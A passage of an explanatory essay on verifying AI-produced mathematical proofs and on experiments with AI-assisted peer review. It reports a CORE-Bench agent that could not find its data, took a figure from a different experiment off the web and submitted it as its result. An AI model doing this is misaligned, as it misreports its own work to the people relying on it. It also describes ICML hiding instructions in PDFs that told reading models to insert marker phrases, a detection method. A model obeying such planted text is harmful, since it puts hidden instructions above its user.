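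The theorem was true even though people had some of the steps wrong, with serious departures about once in every 440 pages. This fits how mathematicians describe refereeing. Kevin Buzzard, who led a separate effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, says in Plus that referees don't always check every line, but try to "convince themselves that the methods used are strong enough". That seems to work well for theorems that many specialists have studied and used for decades. It is less reassuring for the average paper, which a referee or two may have read closely and few others ever will.

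### Theorems that nobody had understood

The third case is different because no human proof existed. In a "unique game", one assigns values to variables under many constraints. Each constraint links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the constraints can be satisfied at once from games in which almost none can. An NP-hard problem is one that almost certainly no fast program can solve. If he is right, it is also NP-hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions to many practical optimization problems.

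OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a Lean version. It was one of 372 families of results, covering 722 manuscripts, from an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's most powerful mode. Only some of the results came with Lean proofs. The three manuscripts withdrawn soon afterwards all lacked them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

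Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career. He reports that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and important claims scattered throughout. The proof depends on a strange new error-correcting code that she called "alien craziness". Here the computer could establish that the theorem was true weeks or months before any specialist could have formed an opinion.

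A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, as a paper and a Lean proof. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper to learn why the theorem holds would be studying an argument that no computer had checked.

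A correct theorem can also prove less than its headline suggests. Yang–Mills theory underlies the physics of subatomic particles, and there is a million-dollar prize for proving that it exists in a rigorous mathematical sense and has a further property called a mass gap. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence part. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists checked that the Lean statement, part of about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the prize's official rules explicitly exclude this weak form of existence unless the prover also establishes other properties. Neither side disputes the logic of the proof, but they disagree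 about what the theorem amounts to, and they have to settle that by reading definitions and arguing.

AI systems can help with this work too. Anthropic's agents checked one another's statements, and a model could translate a formal statement back into ordinary language for comparison with the original question. But the statement has to match what Khot, Erdős or the prize committee meant, and a model that misread the question when writing the statement could easily misread it again when checking.

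### What mathematicians want from a proof

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that this harms mathematics because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Heidari and Mohseni note that the Leiden Declaration also bases its rules for AI on the value of understanding. The Association for Human Mathematics went further, calling OpenAI's October release a "demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to stop working with the company, according to *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* in the Czech newspaper e15.

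William Thurston, another Fields medallist, had made the central argument in 1994, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He argued that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think carefully and critically about ideas, and only secondarily because they check formal arguments. The classification partly supports him. The mathematicians who proved it made mistakes in the details, but they understood the subject well enough that the mistakes did not invalidate the theorem.

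Thurston's evidence came partly from his own career. In the 1970s he proved a great deal about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians left the subject, because they assumed he would soon finish it and his papers were hard to learn from. He concluded that people had wanted understanding more than a list of answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much of his time explaining his way of thinking, and other mathematicians joined in.

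The foliations story looks uncomfortably relevant now. e15 reports that OpenAI's release settled 16 problems that the French mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin had worked on for years. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out their own major result because they had heard rumours of the AI proof. If a field's experts leave, nobody will be able to explain its theorems or judge which new ones matter.

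But AI proofs don't have to stay obscure. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, spent a year working with AI models on a conjecture from 1965 about listing arrangements of objects by swapping neighbours. Their proof ran to about 150 pages and more than 100,000 lines of Lean. In September 2026 he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to start again without seeing that proof, according to IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026). Within hours the model proposed sorting the arrangements into neat blocks and joining the blocks together, and the new proof takes fewer than 30 pages. Lean accepted both proofs, but the second shows much more clearly why the theorem holds.

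Something similar is happening with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026 and released about 17 million lines of Lean. Others soon cut these down to 300,000, and Fields medallists have begun to understand the argument, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

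The mathematicians' reply changes what a referee is for. It does not give people back any advantage in checking whether a proof is correct, and the Fields medallists did not ask for one. When a paper comes with a Lean proof, its referee could stop looking for errors in the argument and instead judge whether the statement is the right one, whether it matters, and whether a reader could learn from the explanation. That would be a better use of a specialist than much present refereeing, but some papers with correct proofs would be unpublishable until somebody had explained them.

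### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a milder version of this argument in the 1970s, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then showed, case by case, that no such map could contain any of them, a check that nobody could do by hand.

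The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changes what "proof" means. He thought a traditional proof was one a mathematician could survey from beginning to end. Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who proves many theorems in the usual way and then begins to announce results, saying only that he has verified them himself. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer had the same form. We may have good reasons to trust the machine, but they come from experience, as in the natural sciences, rather than from following the argument.

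Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being able to survey a proof matters for checking it, not for whether it is a proof, so a longer proof may need better methods of checking. Proof assistants have strengthened that reply. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a system similar to Lean, so mathematicians no longer had to trust programs written specially for the problem. Lean also differs from Simon, who offers only his word, because anyone can download a Lean proof and run it through several kernels. The comparison with traditional proof was also somewhat unfair to computers, since everyone who relied on the classification before 2026 was trusting colleagues for thousands of pages they had not read.

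Tymoczko's worry still applies to whether people understand a proof. Heidari and Mohseni observe that mathematicians came to accept the Appel–Haken proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood both the strategy and the program that checked the cases. When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, mathematicians had better evidence that the conjecture was true than they had for the four-colour theorem in 1976, but they understood much less about why it was true.

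### Why laboratories have no kernel

None of this carries over directly to experimental science, because a chemist cannot put a physical sample into the computer the way a mathematician can put in everything that bears on a proof. Lean could check the calculation that turns a pellet's resistance into a conductivity, but the chemist would have to enter the measured resistance as an assumption, along with the claim that all of it comes from the pellet.

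A formal version of the paper's argument might still be useful, because it would list everything the argument assumes, including things the authors had not thought to mention, and so tell other chemists what to test. But somebody would have to do the testing, and laboratories can disagree, so Defector's remark that "wet labs don't lie" is true only of the materials. The eight groups that measured the same powders got very different results, and no program could have determined which was right.

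Even a perfect proof about a physical theory doesn't settle how well the theory describes nature. Solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", with quantities in the flow growing beyond any limit, as Quanta Magazine explains. No real river will do this, because the equations treat water as continuous and stop describing it at the scale of molecules. Likewise, physicists have trusted Yang–Mills theory for decades because its predictions match experiments extremely well. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the prize problem, calls the Yang–Mills proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, according to Mint.

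The kernel also explains why AI has advanced so fast in mathematics. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. A computer could easily sort the correct Lean proofs from the failures, whereas a laboratory may need weeks to reject a single wrong idea about a lithium conductor. AI's record at proving theorems is therefore weak evidence about how well it would judge claims in chemistry or medicine, where neither AI nor people have a check as easy and reliable as a kernel.

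## How people check when AI helps them

Outside mathematics, a person usually still decides whether a claim holds up, but now often uses a language model to help. Reviewers who work this way mostly say it makes their reviews better and quicker to write. Experiments have found smaller benefits, and in one, people with AI found fewer serious errors than people without it.

### How many reviewers use AI

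In a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers, more than half of about 1,600 researchers said they had used AI when reviewing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* describes how ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, put each reviewer under one of two rules in 2026. The conservative rule banned language models. The permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

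After the review process ended, 1,486 reviewers and organisers answered an anonymous survey. About half of the reviewers had used a model, including 22.5 per cent of those under the ban. Among those under the permissive rule, 36.5 per cent admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model for criticisms. Many blamed their workload or said they did not know which uses were allowed.

Two other methods gave very different figures for how many reviewers broke the ban. ICML hid instructions in the PDFs telling any model that read them to include two randomly chosen phrases in its answer. This caught about 1.5 per cent of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, but it could catch only reviewers who uploaded the file and copied out the result. An AI-text detector, run on a sample, classed only about half of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. Detectors make mistakes,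 and reviewers may not admit to breaking a rule, so the true share probably lies between the survey's figure and the detector's. A journal that bans AI should still expect some of its reviews to contain AI's judgments.

### AI comments on human reviews

The largest experiment so far kept human reviewers in charge. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026). They randomly sorted submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive AI feedback.

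An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed wrong or petty ones, and a fifth put them in order. Automatic tests blocked feedback that only repeated what the reviewer had written. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs saw the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

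The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, and reviewers revised 26.6 per cent of them, compared with 9.4 per cent of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. About a third of the revisions would probably have happened anyway. Thakkar and colleagues drew 100 pairs of original and revised reviews from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Two researchers compared the pairs without knowing which version was which and preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time, so this figure shows how much the advice helped those who took it. Authors' replies were 6 per cent longer when a reviewer had been selected for feedback. The conference accepted 32.3 per cent of the papers with feedback and 30.8 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could explain.

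The trial shows that AI can make reviews clearer, but it did not measure whether the reviews became more accurate. The system rarely told reviewers that they had misread a paper, because its developers allowed this only when it could quote a passage proving it. Even then, the reviewer might not drop the objection. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. When the system pointed out that the paper had results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) found that ICLR reviewers more generally welcomed help with clarity but resisted feedback that challenged their authority to evaluate the paper.

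### Allowing AI compared with banning it

ICML also ran an experiment with its two rules. Among the papers whose authors accepted either rule, it randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive rule. It accepted 27.0 per cent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 per cent of those under the permissive rule, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7 per cent longer. The area chairs, who oversee reviewers, rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for length halved this small gap.

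The organisers also randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one rule or the other and examined the 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. The scores differed by only 0.002 points, and the area chairs' ratings showed no difference in quality.

These results are less conclusive than they look, because the experiment compared two rules and many reviewers broke them. The data are consistent with a true difference in scores between the two rules of up to about 0.07 points in either direction. According to the survey, the share of reviewers using AI was 69 percentage points higher under the permissive rule than under the ban. If that is right, using AI changed a reviewer's scores by at most about 0.07 / 0.69 = 0.1 points on average. But the detector found a gap in AI use of only 13 percentage points between the two randomly assigned groups. If that is closer to the truth, AI could have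 changed scores by about 0.07 / 0.13 = 0.5 points without the experiment detecting it.

Of the reviewers who used AI and responded, 76 per cent said it had saved them time and 76 per cent said it had improved their reviews. The area chairs' ratings don't support a large improvement, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them. But if reviewers did save time and their reviews were no worse, conferences that are short of reviewers would benefit substantially. Neither trial could show whether AI helped reviewers catch errors, because nobody knew which papers contained them.

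### Teams that looked for known errors

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, knew about errors in the papers they used. At seven one-day events in 2024, they gave 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, published social science articles with the original data and code. The researchers worked in 103 teams, mostly of three. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few key numbers, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two further tests of the result.

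The organisers randomly chose how each team worked. Some used no AI, and others used ChatGPT as they liked. The AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, the code or the data themselves. Brodeur and colleagues counted an error as major if it could affect the paper's claims, such as merging two datasets incorrectly.

| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
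| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the key numbers | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often and as quickly as the teams without AI, but found fewer than half as many major errors. They found slightly more minor errors, though that difference could be due to chance. They raised no more false alarms than the other teams, so their main problem was missing errors.

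The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far behind today's models. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on part of the same work in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Five people tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science, and each person used GPT-5.4 for half of their attempts. Attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long, and five of those 25 attempts reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, the agent did all the work. The five people also co-wrote the study, which had no verified answers to score them against.

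AI-led reproduction has improved a lot since 2024, but Nadgir and colleagues did not ask anyone to look for errors. Nobody seems to have repeated the error-finding part of the 2024 experiment with current models. An AI-assisted team would probably find many more errors today, since models alone now find most errors planted in medical papers. It is unclear whether people using such a model would still look for the errors it misses.

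Nadgir and colleagues also ran agents on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent has to reproduce a paper's results from its code, and some of the failures show what a person would need to look for. The best agents now score between 97 and 100 per cent. Of 56 failures by various agents, 18 came from computing or reporting the wrong quantity, which gave an ordinary-looking number. One agent could not find its data, so it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from a different experiment. Asking agents how sure they are doesn't help much. In repeated runs, they succeeded 93 per cent of the time but gave an average confidence of 32 per cent, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

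### Accepting what the machine suggests

Automation bias may explain why the AI-assisted teams overlooked major errors, although Brodeur and colleagues did not test for it. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick isolated it in a simpler task. They had students monitor the gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it 65 per cent of the time.

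Experience reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from AI. They deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

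The mistake the students made when the aid failed to report something is probably the more dangerous one for a referee. A referee can check a criticism in an AI report. But if the report on a lithium conductor doesn't mention how the authors measured the pellet's thickness, the referee may assume that the model checked it and found nothing wrong.

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, use "verification debt" to mean checks that people have put off. They propose that researchers stop before relying on an AI contribution, restate the claim, look for objections and hidden assumptions, examine the evidence, and record whether they accept, revise, reject or defer it. They have not yet tested the procedure, but Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found evidence for the general idea. Participants relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to make their own decision first or wait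 for the advice. They liked these designs least, so busy reviewers would probably skip the pause if they could.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. This matters more as AI reviewers improve, because a referee who edits a model's list of errors may delete real ones. A journal can avoid this by keeping the referee's list separate from the model's, which also preserves the advantage of a mixed panel.

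### Losing the skill

People who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. This was not a randomized trial, and the patients in the two periods may have differed, but the fall is large for such a short time.

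Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one. In a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17 per cent worse. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

No comparable study of peer reviewers seems to exist. Reviewers missed most of the errors in the BMJ's tests long before language models, so they may have less skill to lose than experienced doctors. The danger is greater for newcomers, who learn to judge papers partly by reviewing them, and 37 per cent of those who gave their position in the ICML survey were doctoral students. As Celik and Al-Hashimi point out, early-career researchers may not yet know enough to recognise a bad answer. The Turkish experiment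 suggests that a tool like the one at ICLR, which comments on a reviewer's own draft, would do less harm than one that writes the draft. Thakkar and colleagues did not test whether reviewers who got feedback wrote better reviews the next time.

Somebody has to stay able to test the AI, so journals could ask each referee to review an occasional paper without it, as pilots practise flying by hand. Reviews of those papers would be a little less accurate, but journals would learn whether their referees were getting worse at reviewing unaided.

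### Where reviewers look

AI can also change which parts of a paper a referee examines. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) argues that human reviews are valuable for what they add to an AI assessment. If two reviewers see the same assessment, they may investigate the same things and share its blind spots. Giving the assessment to only one reviewer can therefore be better than giving it to both or to neither.

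Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an AI report covers half of a paper's flaws, such as mistakes in arithmetic and statistics, but not the other half, such as an electrical contact that adds to the measured resistance. A referee without the report finds any given flaw half the time. A referee with the report finds 95 per cent of the flaws it covers but only 20 per cent of the others, because the report draws attention away from them. The two referees work independently.

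| Who sees the AI report | Covered flaws that both miss | Other flaws that both miss | All flaws that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither referee | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| One referee | 2.5% | 40% | 21% |
| Both referees | 0.25% | 64% | 32% |

The result changes if the report saves referees so much time that they look harder for other flaws. If a referee with the report found 60 per cent of those flaws, the pair would miss 8 per cent of all flaws when both referees saw the report and 11 per cent when only one did. The best policy therefore depends on whether the report helps referees find other flaws or distracts them. The 2024 reproducibility experiment is a small piece of evidence that it distracts them, since teams with ChatGPT found fewer of the errors that mattered most.

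Holding back the report until the reviews are in doesn't fully solve the problem. Gans points out that reviewers who know in advance which issues the AI will check may stop checking them. He adds that many reviewers may already use AI privately. If their tools make similar errors, an official report could help by replacing some of that private use. NeurIPS set up an experiment with AI-assisted reviewing in 2026, and many ICML reviewers wanted their conference to supply a private, approved model.

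Gans suggests that journals randomly choose which reviewers receive the report, then compare how much reviewers disagree when they have it and when they don't. Journals can do this without knowing a paper's true quality. But reviewers might agree more because they found the same real flaw or because they copied the same mistake. Including some papers with planted flaws would help a journal tell these apart.

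### Four ways to divide the work

Journals can combine people and AI in several ways, and under any of them the person's part could become a formality.

| Division of work | What would reveal a formality |
|---|---|
| AI reviews first and a person decides | The person repeats false criticisms that the journal has planted in the AI's report |
| A person reviews first and AI comments | First drafts become thinner over the years, especially on points the AI will check |
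| AI does only mechanical checks | Reviewers rate a paper's importance higher when they see that it passed the checks |
| The AI review and the author's reply go straight to the editor | The editor's decision stays the same when the journal removes the reply or swaps in a weak one |

Having AI review a paper before the referees do saves the most reviewing time of any arrangement that keeps referees. *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends this order, provided that journals limit AI to tasks they can validate, let authors respond, and leave the final judgment to human reviewers. The risk is that referees start from the AI's opinion. Counting how often editors overrule the AI is not enough to detect this, because a good AI rarely needs overruling. A mathematical model of reviewing in *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) predicts that reviewers' effort collapses suddenly once AI passes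 a certain level of ability. If that is right, a journal whose reviewers were careful last year would have to test them again after each new AI model.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening suggests a better version of AI first. For about half of nearly 106,000 women, AI estimated the risk from each mammogram and decided whether one or two radiologists would read it. Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers in this group than in the other, with 44 per cent fewer readings. Journals could use AI to decide how many referees a paper needs, but they seldom get evidence as clear as the biopsies that showed the Swedish doctors which suspected cancers were real.

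When a person reviews first, as at ICLR, the journal or conference has a record of what the reviewer thought before the AI commented. This arrangement is the best protection against automation bias, and the easiest to check because every review has two versions to compare. However, it adds to the reviewer's work and depends on reviewers not consulting a model privately before they write the first version.

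In *Peer Review 2027*, Munger prefers to use AI for concrete tasks, such as checking that a paper's code reproduces its results, and insists on keeping people in the evaluation. Most ICML respondents also supported using AI to edit or understand papers and were more doubtful about letting it judge them. Although this division is easy to explain, the 36.5 per cent who admitted forbidden uses are evidence that it is hard to maintain. It also leaves much of what AI can now do unused, since models can find serious flaws in a paper's methods as well as typos and wrong totals.

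King and Worthington's proposal to send the AI review and the author's reply straight to the editor would take the least work, but it relies most heavily on one person, the editor. The author knows the paper better than the editor, wants it accepted, and may have had a model write the reply. An editor with little time might choose whichever text sounds more confident. Asking an outside specialist about one disputed point in each paper would make the editor's judgment much better informed and take the specialist far less time than a full review.

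Most of these tests require journals to occasionally deceive their editors or reviewers. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts false images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, then notifies the screener that the image was a test. Journals could likewise warn reviewers that some AI reports contain planted mistakes, and correct each mistake before anybody decides on the paper. The warning alone might make reviewers read the reports more carefully.
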